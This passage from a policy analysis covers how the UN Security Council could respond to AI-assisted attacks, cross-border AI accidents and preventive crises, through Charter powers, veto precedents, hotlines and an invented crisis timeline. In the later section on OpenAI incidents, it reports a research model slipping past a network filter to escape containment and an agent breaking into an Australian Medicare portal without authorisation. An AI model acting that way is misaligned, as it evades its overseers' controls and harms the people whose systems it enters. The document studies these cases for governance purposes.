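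Courts disagree about how far they may review the Council's decisions. In the 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said it had no general power to review UN decisions, but it considered the objections to them anyway. Talmon cites a 1997 ruling by the tribunal for Rwanda that judges can't review whether a threat to the peace exists. No court has the power to annul a Council resolution.

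European judges have instead challenged how governments carry out resolutions. In the best-known case, the Council put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on a sanctions list for suspected links to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had not been able to see the evidence or answer it. Gordon's *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* treats such rulings as support for the charge that the Council has overreached. If the Council sanctioned an AI engineer because of secret intelligence about a cyberattack, European courts might well object again.

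The last check on the Council is that governments may refuse to comply, as *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006), a report from IILJ, a New York University law institute, points out. This check works slowly, though. Hurd argues in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* that lawyers interpret the Council's limits in light of its past actions, so each expansion of its powers that governments tolerate makes the next easier to defend.

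For AI, the most practical limit is that the Council can reach companies only through states, because Article 25 binds only UN members. If the Council wanted OpenAI's records, it would have to order the United States to obtain them, and the US government would have to do so under its own laws. A US statute from 1945 lets the president enforce sanctions that the Council orders under Article 41, but a president who disliked the order could choose not to act, and a company could challenge the measures in court.

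Some lawyers, however, think the Council can bind private parties directly. De Souza Dias notes that its resolutions have made demands of armed groups and individuals. On this view, the Council could address technology companies by name, for example by requiring social media firms to moderate violent content in Myanmar. Even if this view is correct, the Council has no police or courts to enforce an order against a company in California, so it would still need the US government's help.

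### How the law applies to the three crises

The Council's authority depends on what has happened, and on how much harm it has done.

| Power | AI-assisted attack | Cross-border AI accident | Preventive crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and recommend (Articles 33–38) | Clear | Clear if it could cause friction between states | Clear |
| Find a threat to the peace (39) | Clear for physical harm, arguable for data alone | Clear for grave harm, arguable for a near miss | Arguable for the project, clear for a planned strike |
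| Order temporary restraint (40) | Clear for serious attacks | Clear for grave harm | Arguable for the project, clear for a planned strike |
| Impose sanctions or block networks (41) | Clear for serious attacks | Clear for grave harm | Arguable |
| Authorise force (42) | Arguable for most attacks | Weak | Weak |

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a hospital is the easiest of these cases, because the Council would have the same authority whether AI or people wrote the malware. It could find a threat to the peace before anyone had identified the attacker, but it couldn't impose sanctions until it knew whom to punish. This difficulty is common with AI because the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes.

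Attacks that damage only data are less certain to count as threats to the peace under Article 39. According to De Souza Dias, the threats the Council has identified so far have had at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm. The 2017 NotPetya malware would probably have met that standard, because it disrupted Ukraine's main airport and state banks and shut down automatic radiation sensors at the Chernobyl nuclear site, where staff had to take readings by hand. An AI system that quietly altered a country's bank records might not meet it, although the economic damage could be enormous. De Souza Dias thinks the Council may come to treat such harm as a threat too, and nothing in Article 39 prevents it.

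The Council can act on a cross-border AI accident even if nobody intended harm, as the Ebola resolution shows. If an AI system were copying itself between countries and disabling hospitals, the Council could order every state to shut down the computers the system was using. Most accidents will be much smaller. The OpenAI agent in Australia's health database posed no obvious threat to the peace, since the United States and Australia are allies. The same agent in a rival's air force network would justify at least an investigation under Article 34, because the rival might mistake it for an attack. Force would rarely be lawful or useful, because the developer's home government could normally have the system switched off.

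The hardest case is the preventive crisis, in which one state is training a model that a rival considers catastrophic, but nothing has gone wrong so far. The state training the model could say that research on its own soil is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of such matters except for enforcement under Chapter VII, so the argument would again be about whether there is a threat to the peace.

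The best precedent for finding that the development of advanced AI threatens international peace is the Council's treatment of nuclear weapons. In 1992 the Council declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and in 2006 it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium although Iran had no bomb. But everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, and Iran had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No treaty forbids training a powerful AI model, and experts disagree about how dangerous the next one will be. De Souza Dias also reads the word "threat" as implying that the harm is imminent, which would be hard to show for a system that doesn't exist yet. The Council has enough discretion to make the finding, but doing so would go further than these precedents.

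The rival has an even weaker case for acting alone. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack. The sabotage and bombing that *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as a source of stability would therefore be very hard to justify legally without the Council's approval.

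A state that prepares to bomb another's data centre is threatening force, which Article 2(4) forbids, and the Council has dealt with threatened wars since its earliest years. It could find that the confrontation endangers peace without deciding the hardest question, which is whether the AI project does. It could then use Article 40 to ask one side to hold off its strike and the other to pause its largest training run while inspectors examine it. However, governments could learn to threaten a strike whenever they want a rival's project stopped.

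## Whether the permanent members would let the Council act

The Charter gives the Security Council enough authority for most AI crises, but any permanent member can block its use. The permanent members' record on technology is the best guide to what they would do. They have discussed it often but agreed on very little, and the Council is not known to have adopted a resolution about a cyber operation by one state against another.

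### Twenty-three meetings and one text

Security Council Report counts 23 Council meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. In that period the Council adopted one stand-alone text on the subject, the presidential statement of October 2024. It has also mentioned technology in many resolutions on other subjects, most consistently in those on terrorism.

Elected members did much of the Council's work on technology. Estonia and South Korea organised the two large debates on cyber threats, in June 2021 and June 2024, and Switzerland wrote the presidential statement. The Council has no separate agenda item on technology and receives no regular reports on it, so the subject comes up only when a member raises it. The elected members who have often done so leave after two years.

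France was the only permanent member to join a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025. Slovenia initiated the statement on its last day as a Council member, and Denmark and Greece were the only others to join. According to the Stimson Center, the four promised to "remain seized of" what AI means for the Council's mandate, meaning they would keep paying attention to it. Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so from January 2027 France will be the only signatory still on the Council.

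The permanent members are willing to discuss the subject. The United Kingdom held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States and France have held others since. Even Russia, which opposes regular Council meetings on cyber threats, convened an informal meeting in December 2025 on the "uncontrolled use" of low-orbit satellites, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue*. These meetings don't commit members to anything, so holding them is weak evidence of how they would vote.

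### What the members cut in October 2024

Switzerland circulated its first draft of the presidential statement on 4 October 2024. Members met once in person and then negotiated by email, under a "silence procedure" in which a draft counts as agreed if nobody objects before a deadline. Security Council Report's *Briefing on “Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments”* (2024) says members broke the silence three times before agreeing to a revised text on 21 October.

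By then it had lost most of its practical content:

- The first draft invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances when analysing conflicts and planning missions, and to brief the Council on them every year. One member had this removed.
- An early draft mentioned using science in peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention. That also went at one member's request.
- Early drafts called for responsible and ethical use of technology and referred to the laws of war and human rights law. One member objected, and only a general reference to international law and the Charter survived.
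- The members dropped the word "anticipate", although the meeting for which Switzerland wrote the text was about "anticipating" the effects of science.

Members also added to the text. One wanted it to acknowledge the General Assembly's work, and several wanted more help for countries with less technology. In the final text, the Council recognized that science brings both promise and risk, and committed to considering it more systematically. According to a United Nations (2024) press release, experts had urged the Council that same morning to keep up with quantum technology and artificial general intelligence.

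The published accounts do not name the objectors or say whether the same state requested each cut, so they don't show that a permanent member was responsible. Russia argued at the meeting that the Council should not encroach on the Assembly's peacekeeping committee, which could explain the second cut but doesn't prove that Russia asked for it. An elected member could also have forced the cuts, because a presidential statement needs every member's consent. If an elected member objected, Switzerland might have kept more of its draft by proposing a resolution and outvoting that member.

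### Why Estonia dropped its cyber draft

Estonia had tried something similar on cybersecurity three years earlier. After the debate in June 2021, it approached the other members one by one about a mild draft presidential statement. The draft expressed concern about the malicious use of ICTs, called for cooperation, noted that existing international law applies and praised the progress through the Assembly.

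Council members generally supported these aims, but they disagreed over the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the General Assembly's negotiations. Estonia gave up on the text, and the Council still has no stand-alone text on cybersecurity.

All five permanent members had accepted in the Assembly's process that the Charter applies in cyberspace, but they disagree about what follows from this in international law. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a cyber operation can be an "armed attack", which would permit self-defence, if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one. Common examples of damage on that scale are a nuclear meltdown or a breached dam above a town. According to Security Council Report, China wants states to handle the question "with prudence" so that they don't legitimise conflict, and Russia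 says there is no consensus on it. A government about to retaliate could quote whatever the Council said, so even a bland sentence on the law matters to all five.

### More meetings in 2026

The Council discussed technology repeatedly in 2026. In January it held an emergency meeting on an American military operation in Venezuela in which cyber operations reportedly played a supporting role. In March the United States convened meetings on technology in children's education during conflict and on the critical minerals used in AI hardware. The informal dialogue on AI and the frontier AI briefing took place in September. In October the members debated maritime security, including cyberattacks on shipping, according to Global Issues. In November the new informal expert group met, and six days later the Council debated how to resolve conflicts amid rapid technological change.

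None of these meetings is known to have produced an agreed text on AI or cybersecurity. The closest text was the presidential statement on terrorism, with new wording on technology, that members were due to adopt on 11 September. If adopted, it would be more evidence that the Council agrees on technology most easily when the concern is its use by terrorists.

The permanent members' speeches on 23 September help explain the lack of a text. Xinhua reports that France urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. The United Kingdom wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for accidents. China called for cooperation. Russia wanted humans to keep control of AI but said each state should choose its own controls, and the United States also rejected global governance. Russia and the United States therefore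 share a reason to oppose a strong Council mechanism.

António Guterres didn't ask for one in November either. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and credible, independent oversight. He pointed them to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which belong to the General Assembly.

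### Georgia, Albania and Lebanon

In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit Georgia's government institutions, courts, media and companies. Georgia wrote to the Council on 21 February 2020 and asked the international community to react appropriately, but did not formally request a meeting. It then approached some members informally. They considered an open briefing but settled on a closed discussion under "any other business", partly because of the scale of the attack and partly because some members had reservations about meeting in public.

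The discussion took place on 5 March and had no formal outcome. Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and Russia replied that nobody had produced any evidence. Georgia got publicity and the support of three members. Most of the just over four months between the attack and the discussion had passed before Georgia wrote to the Council, so a faster Council would not have helped much.

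In September 2022 Albania told the Council in a letter that it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on its government's digital systems. Iran rejected the accusation in a letter the next day. Security Council Report describes both letters but no Council meeting about the attack.

This is the most revealing of the three cases, because Albania was an elected member of the Council at the time and Iran had no veto. Albania could have raised the attack itself under "any other business". It may have expected Russia to protect Iran, or preferred to work with its NATO allies. Either way, it saw little reason to do much more than send the Council a letter, even though it had a serious complaint and a named culprit.

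Lebanon asked for an emergency meeting about the exploding pagers, and the Council met in public on 20 September 2024, three days after the first explosions. Several members said that malicious use of information and communications technologies can cause direct physical harm. The Council adopted no resolution, and Israel's closest ally, the United States, could have vetoed one.

Lebanon called this a cyberattack, but somebody had hidden explosives in the devices before they reached their users, so it was at least as much physical sabotage. The Council probably met quickly because of the deaths and injuries more than the technology. Visible incidents reach the Council quickly even when the accused is a permanent member. Poland reported Russian drones in its airspace on the night of 9 September 2025. Russia denied the charge, but the Council held an emergency briefing on 12 September.

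None of the three governments called the incidents a "use of force" or an "armed attack", the Charter's strongest terms, or invoked Article 39, which opens the way to sanctions. They wrote about sovereignty, security and civilian harm instead. Security Council Report finds the same caution in most of the letters it examined, including Iran's complaints about Stuxnet, the malware that damaged its nuclear facilities. The caution is understandable, because a government that says it has suffered an armed attack will face pressure at home to respond with force, and other states may later apply the same definition to the actions of that government's own hackers.

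These cases show that governments expect little from the Council after a cyber incident, perhaps partly because of the veto and partly because it is hard to prove anything. None of the cases came to a vote, so they don't show how the permanent members would vote.

### How far the rules limit a veto

A permanent member can't veto a procedural decision, so it can't stop nine other members from discussing its conduct. Starting an investigation is harder. When the great powers explained the veto to other governments in 1945, they argued that it had to cover even a decision to investigate, because that decision could start a chain of events ending in enforcement. They also claimed a veto over whether a question was procedural.

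The Soviet Union used this "double veto" in 1948 to block a subcommittee on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In 1959 it failed to block a subcommittee on fighting in Laos. The Council voted ten to one, with the Soviet Union opposed, and the Council's president ruled that setting up a subsidiary body was procedural, so the veto did not apply. The ruling is a useful precedent for creating a fact-finding body on a cyber incident. But it is old, the Soviet Union never accepted it, and a body created over a permanent member's objection would get no access to that member's networks.

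Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on any decision under Chapter VI, including a decision to investigate. If Russia or the United States were accused of a cyberattack, it should therefore be unable to veto an inquiry, although the other permanent members still could.

The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement once worked in a case that resembles a cyber dispute. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines. When the Council recommended in April 1947 that both governments take the matter to the International Court of Justice, the United Kingdom did not vote. The court later held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines, though nobody had proved who laid them.

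States have rarely honoured the duty since. The last example lawyers usually cite is from 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann. In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that rejected the referendum in Crimea and urged a peaceful settlement. An accused state can deny that it is a party, call the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or argue that the draft isn't really under Chapter VI. The first excuse would be especially easy in a cyber case, since the accused usually denies any involvement.

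If a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. The Council vote is procedural, so nobody can veto it. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it cannot order them.

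Taking a vetoed matter to the General Assembly worked fairly well in 1956, after Britain and France blocked Council action over their attack on Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and British and French troops left by the end of the year. American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the Assembly's votes. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in an emergency session of the Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw, but it kept its troops in Ukraine.

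Under Resolution 76/262, adopted in 2022, the General Assembly must hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The state that cast the veto can speak first, and the resolution invites the Council to send a special report. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a draft on nuclear weapons in orbit that 13 of the 15 members had supported. It had to defend its vote publicly in the Assembly, but the Council still has no resolution on the subject. The procedure makes a veto more embarrassing, which may deter a government that cares about its reputation among other states, but it is unlikely to deter one that thinks its most important AI project is at stake.

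### What the rivals agreed on in 2001 and 2004

The strongest evidence against this pessimism is that the permanent members have acted together when they feared the same thing. The Council unanimously condemned the attacks on New York and Washington on 12 September 2001, the day after they happened. Sixteen days later, in a meeting that took a few minutes, it adopted resolution 1373, which imposed lasting duties on every state.

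American policy changed quickly in 2001. In July, the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons, after years of negotiation. By the end of September, after the September 11 attacks, it was drafting binding rules for the whole world. Its current opposition to international control of AI might also weaken after a sufficiently frightening attack or accident.

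Self-interest and sympathy for the United States both helped the resolution pass in 2001. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya and China faced unrest in Xinjiang, and both governments described their opponents as terrorists. The resolution did not define terrorism, so each could apply it to its own enemies.

Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, took longer. President George W. Bush proposed such a resolution to the General Assembly in September 2003. Early in 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, which made the danger much easier to believe. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves for months before giving the elected members a draft in March. China would not accept language on intercepting ships, so the United States removed the word "interdict". The Council adopted the resolution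 unanimously in April.

In both cases the permanent members gave up very little. They already had most of the laws that the resolutions required, and resolution 1540 did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. The United States and China would give up more under a resolution on AI if it restricted their companies and military projects.

The agreement on terrorism also seems to have weakened, given the five years without a presidential statement on it. Members who share a fear can agree on a resolution quickly, but they may not still be cooperating years later.

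### Which AI crisis looks most like those cases

The permanent members would be most likely to let the Council act on a serious AI accident that crossed borders. No government wants an AI system that nobody controls to succeed, just as none wants a terrorist group to. If such a system were spreading through hospitals and banks in several countries, all five permanent members would have reasons to stop it, and none would have to admit to an attack.

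The accidents so far, at Hugging Face and in the Australian health database, have not had this effect, and the United States still opposes global governance. The harm was limited, and both known victims were in friendly countries. An American company was responsible each time, so the burden of new rules would fall first on the United States, whereas in 2001 and 2004 it fell mostly on other countries. The Council would therefore find it easier to agree on an order to contain one runaway system than on permanent rules for the companies that build them.

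An AI-assisted attack would resemble the September 2001 attacks only if terrorists carried it out. The Council would find it harder to act against criminals, because governments may disagree about who protects them. At the Council's November 2024 meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals, the United States accused Russia of letting ransomware gangs operate from its territory.

If the attacker has no veto, the outcome depends on whether a permanent member will protect it. The Council unanimously imposed and tightened sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile programmes from 2006 to 2017, but China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022. If a permanent member carried out the attack, the Council would probably meet, and that member would probably deny responsibility and veto any resolution proposed.

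The preventive crisis is least like either case because the two sides fear each other. The Council's response to preventive attacks has depended heavily on who carried them out. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. In March 2003, after France threatened a veto, the United States and Britain stopped seeking a resolution to authorise their invasion of Iraq and invaded without one. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Council met the same day but adopted no resolution on the strikes.

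Syria in 2013 is a more encouraging precedent. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the United States threatened to strike the Russian-backed Syrian government. The United States and Russia then agreed in Geneva that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and less than two weeks later the Council unanimously made the plan binding. Russia later vetoed renewing the body that was identifying who had used such weapons, but the immediate threat of an American strike had passed.

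Something similar might work for a dangerous AI project in a smaller country. If the project were American or Chinese, the United States and China would have to agree on terms first. The Council could then make their agreement legally binding and ask other states to help carry it out, but it couldn't impose an agreement on either country.

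## Whether a Council procedure could calm a crisis in time

Even when no permanent member objects, the Security Council can calm a crisis only if it acts before anyone retaliates. It met three days after pagers exploded in Lebanon, which was quick for the Council, but a government may decide how to respond on the same day that an attack shuts down its hospitals.

Two governments need four things to step back from such a crisis. Officials who know what is happening and can make decisions have to reach each other. Both sides have to accept basic facts, such as which machines are doing the damage and whether anyone can turn them off. They have to hold back from retaliation while engineers find out more. And each leader needs a way to back down that won't look like surrender at home. The Council is better placed to help with the last two than the first two, because governments can telephone each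 other without it and it has no engineers to establish the facts.

### Who answers the phone

The widest channel is the Points of Contact Directory. When the UN launched it in May 2024, 92 states had named an official. The latest known count, from January 2026, is 121, so 72 UN members had not named one by then.

Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, describes how the UN's disarmament office tests the list. The office emails the contacts and asks them to confirm within 24 hours that they got the message. It sent the first of these "pings" in June 2024 and helped run the first simulation exercise in March 2025. A test with a 24-hour deadline can find dead email addresses, but it reveals little about who would answer a call in the middle of the night. Even simple tests are useful because contact details go out of date, yet UNIDIR (2023) found that only a few of the organisations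 that keep similar lists run them.

The directory only puts two officials in touch. It doesn't do more because some states raised concerns during the negotiations about adding real-time information sharing or a way to resolve disputes, and some objected to using it to pass political judgement on one another's conduct. There is no known public account of it calming a real crisis.

According to the United Nations transcript of the Global Mechanism's meeting in July 2026, Argentina said that the directory's success depends not only on ping tests but also on whether states trust it enough to use it when they need to. At the same meeting, Vanuatu said that the same few officials have to run its side of this channel, a separate network for cybercrime and several regional arrangements. Its delegate said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". Tonga credited its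 existing relationships for the quick help it got when attackers hit its health system, and for its later public attribution of the attack jointly with Australia and New Zealand.

Those relationships were regional, which may be part of why they worked. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, by the European think tank interface, notes that regional bodies often include neighbours on bad terms as well as friendly ones, and use tools such as contact lists and crisis communication mechanisms. But a regional body is little help when the AI company involved is on another continent.

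The United States and Russia had their own channel for cyber incidents. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to link their emergency response teams, to exchange questions about incidents through the centres that handle nuclear notifications, and to set up a direct voice line between senior security officials. Obama's administration used the nuclear centres on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. In April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the cyber channel, and neither government is known to have announced that it has reopened. The nuclear centres kept working, and in November 2024 Russia used them to give the United States about half an hour's notice before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine.

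In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases, and their officials settled its procedures the following year. The dialogue behind it seems to have lapsed after a meeting in October 2017, and there is no public record of anyone using the line in a crisis. The two countries' defence ministries also have a telephone link, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the US defence secretary's request for a call. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 will likewise be useful only if both sides choose to talk.

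The UN Secretary-General can act as a go-between, a role known as "good offices". This doesn't require a vote or a ruling on who is right, and the Secretary-General can telephone both leaders within minutes of hearing the news. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would fill this role in any crisis from 2027 on.

### What the UN did in the Cuban missile crisis

The US and Soviet governments deserve most of the credit for ending the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the acting UN Secretary-General, U Thant of Burma, deserves some. The Security Council adopted nothing, although the crisis is often cited as proof that the UN can pull nuclear powers back from war.

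President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He debated the response in secret until the 22nd, when he announced a naval blockade and asked for a Council meeting. The Council met the next day. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, chaired the meeting because it was his country's turn. Members discussed three draft resolutions but voted on none of them. The American draft demanded the removal of the missiles, the Soviet draft condemned the blockade, and the third asked U Thant to confer with the parties.

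The Council did give the United States somewhere to present its evidence. On 25 October 1962, the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, refused to say whether there were missiles in Cuba, and the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed aerial photographs of the launch sites. The photographs made it much harder for Moscow to deny the facts and allowed other governments to judge the evidence.

U Thant arranged the pause. On 24 October, after more than 40 non-aligned states had urged him to act, he asked Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to suspend arms shipments and Kennedy to suspend the blockade for two to three weeks. Khrushchev accepted, but Kennedy refused because Soviet crews could have finished the missile sites in that time. The next day U Thant made a smaller request, which American officials had suggested to him. He asked that Soviet ships stay away from the blockade line for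 a few days and that American ships avoid a confrontation, and both leaders agreed. This let Khrushchev hold back his ships at the request of the UN rather than on the orders of the US Navy.

The two governments settled the terms directly. Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal over Moscow radio the next day. He used the radio partly for speed, since his letter of 26 October had taken nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963. UN inspectors were supposed to confirm the withdrawal, but Fidel Castro would not let them into Cuba, so the Americans counted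 the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

U Thant's second appeal is the part most worth copying. It was short, blamed nobody and asked each side for a step it could reverse. But Kennedy had six days to think before the crisis became public, and he had photographs of the missile sites. After an AI accident, the affected state might have only hours to respond, and might not know whether the cause was a weapon, a criminal or a mistake.

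### How fast OpenAI knew what its models had done

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long the basic facts can take to emerge, even inside the company responsible.

On 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to reach an outside chatbot, apparently to get help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

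*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a new central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is mildly encouraging for a Council procedure. A leading company suspended its most important work for several days without collapsing, so asking another company to do the same would not be unreasonable.

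The Australian case went much more slowly and is well documented. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that its models entered government websites without authorisation. The Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) examined the incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

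Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

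OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. It waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. At 2.42 on a Thursday morning, it emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the 19th, 92 days after the break-in.

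OpenAI caused most of the delay, but nine days of it came after the company's email. PM&C calls the timing and method of the company's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures, which officials had designed and tested for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident. Nobody was sure how new the incident was, so its wider implications did not get early attention.

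The delay did little harm because the agent did little damage, but between hostile states it could have been dangerous. If Australia had detected the intruder in July and asked the United States about it, an American official could have checked with OpenAI and replied in good faith that no American company was involved. Australia would later have learned that this was false. A government that denies responsibility after an AI accident may be lying, or it may not know yet.

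### Attribution in a hurry

A crisis procedure should deal with stopping an attack before proving who started it, because the attack can often be stopped much sooner. Investigators usually need weeks or months to identify the attacker. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A security researcher stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the malware was checking. The US government did not publicly blame North Korea until December.

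First guesses about who is behind an attack can also be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

UNIDIR published a study of this problem in 2022, Andraž Kastelic's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents: Facts, International Law and Politics*. Security Council Report, which draws on the study, adds that investigations are expensive and fallible, and that some states are much better able to carry them out than others. A poor country might have to rely on an ally's evidence, and the accused state will then say the ally made it up.

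A government in a hurry tends to combine the three parts, announcing that another country has attacked it when it has only seen traffic from that country's servers. Under Kastelic's division, the victim can instead say on the first day which servers the commands came from and ask the other government to act against them. It can wait to assign legal responsibility until investigators have found out who ran the system and on whose orders, and decide on sanctions or retaliation only after that. Under one of the General Assembly's eleven norms, states should likewise consider the wider context of an incident and the difficulty of attribution.

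Governments under attack are right to worry about waiting, because every day without a response gives a guilty state time to destroy evidence. AI also gives attackers a new excuse, that a private company lost control of the system. This will sometimes be true, but if the claim always led to a pause, attackers would soon learn to use it. The pause should therefore depend on what the accused government does next, above all on whether it stops the system and saves the records.

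### An invented crisis, hour by hour

The following case is invented, and its times are estimates. States A and B are hostile neighbours. Neither has a seat on the Council or the protection of a permanent member.

Late on a Saturday, an AI agent gets into a network that eleven hospitals in B share and starts shutting down their servers. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances drive patients to other cities. By hour 3, B's technicians can see that the commands come from a data centre in A. B's armed forces offer to cut the data centre's power with a cyber operation, and the cabinet agrees to decide at hour 12.

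B first tries the directory. A's duty officer answers at hour 4, knows nothing about the incident and denies that A is involved. B then spends about an hour writing a letter to the Council's president and sends it at hour 5. The letter reaches all fifteen members that night, but it can't stop the agent. Its main danger is that an angry draft will accuse A of an attack, and B's ambassador would then have to defend that accusation for days. B would do better to report where the commands came from, describe the harm and ask for help.

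At hour 9, A's foreign ministry calls back and says a private company was testing the agent and has lost control of it. The company has a log of what the agent did, but its lawyers don't want to hand it over. B's generals think this is a cover story.

A Council member asks for a closed meeting, and the ambassadors gather at hour 10, which is fast but possible because they all live in or near New York. Only the fifteen members attend closed consultations, so neither A nor B is present, and most of the ambassadors have no instructions from home yet. They are unlikely to agree on a statement, but they might agree that the president should phone both governments and ask A to disconnect the system and B to wait a day. If that call comes before B's cabinet meets, it may be the most valuable thing the Council does in the crisis. The Secretary-General could make the same call without waiting for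 the meeting.

Suppose B's cabinet decides to wait until the following evening. If it strikes at hour 12 instead, the Council can only try to prevent a second round of attacks.

By hour 18 the Council could hold an informal interactive dialogue with both states. Their ambassadors could then speak to each other in front of the members. Neither ambassador is an engineer, so the dialogue would help much more if A let the company's engineers join by video and answer B's questions about whether the agent is still running and what could stop it. A may refuse, or the engineers may not know the answers.

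Provisional measures under Article 40 would come next. A resolution could call on A to make the company suspend the system and preserve its logs, and on B not to retaliate. If no member objected, the Council could adopt it at about hour 30, but four days may be more realistic. In July 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, the Council took four days to demand that armed groups leave the crash site intact and let investigators in.

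The order could fail for technical reasons even if everybody obeys it. Switching off a computer can erase its working memory, which may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. The drafters should therefore ask the company to disconnect the machines, copy what is on them and only then turn them off. If the agent has copied itself to a third country, A can no longer stop it alone.

A fact-finding team would take longest. UN weapons inspectors were already in Damascus when the sarin attack of August 2013 took place, but they still needed five days to reach the area and 26 to report, and their mandate did not let them say who was responsible. Logs can be sent faster than soil samples, so A's company might hand over a copy within a day. B would then ask whether anyone had edited them. The team could best check this by comparing the logs with the eleven hospitals' own records, which A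 has never held. If the times and commands match, both governments would have an account that neither could easily have made up. It would show what the agent did, though not necessarily what the company or A's government had wanted it to do.

Once they have that account, they can back down fairly easily. The company pays for the damage, A promises tighter rules without admitting to an attack, and B announces that it doesn't regard the incident as a use of force. The Council can welcome these steps in a press statement, which lets both leaders say they acted responsibly at the world's request.

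### The same crisis when A is a permanent member

| Council's option | Time in the invented case | If A is a permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from B | Hour 5 | No change |
| Closed meeting | Hour 10 | A takes part and B does not |
| Dialogue with both states | Hour 18 | A may stay away or talk the others out of it |
| Provisional measures | Hour 30 to day 4 | A can veto them |
| Fact-finding team | Days to weeks | A can probably veto it and can refuse it entry |

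A's status makes little difference in the first ten hours and may even help, because A's ambassador is in the closed meeting and can take the members' request straight to the capital. The meeting would be awkward if A also held the presidency that month, as the Soviet Union did in October 1962. The Council's rules let a president step aside when a question directly concerns his country, but don't require it.

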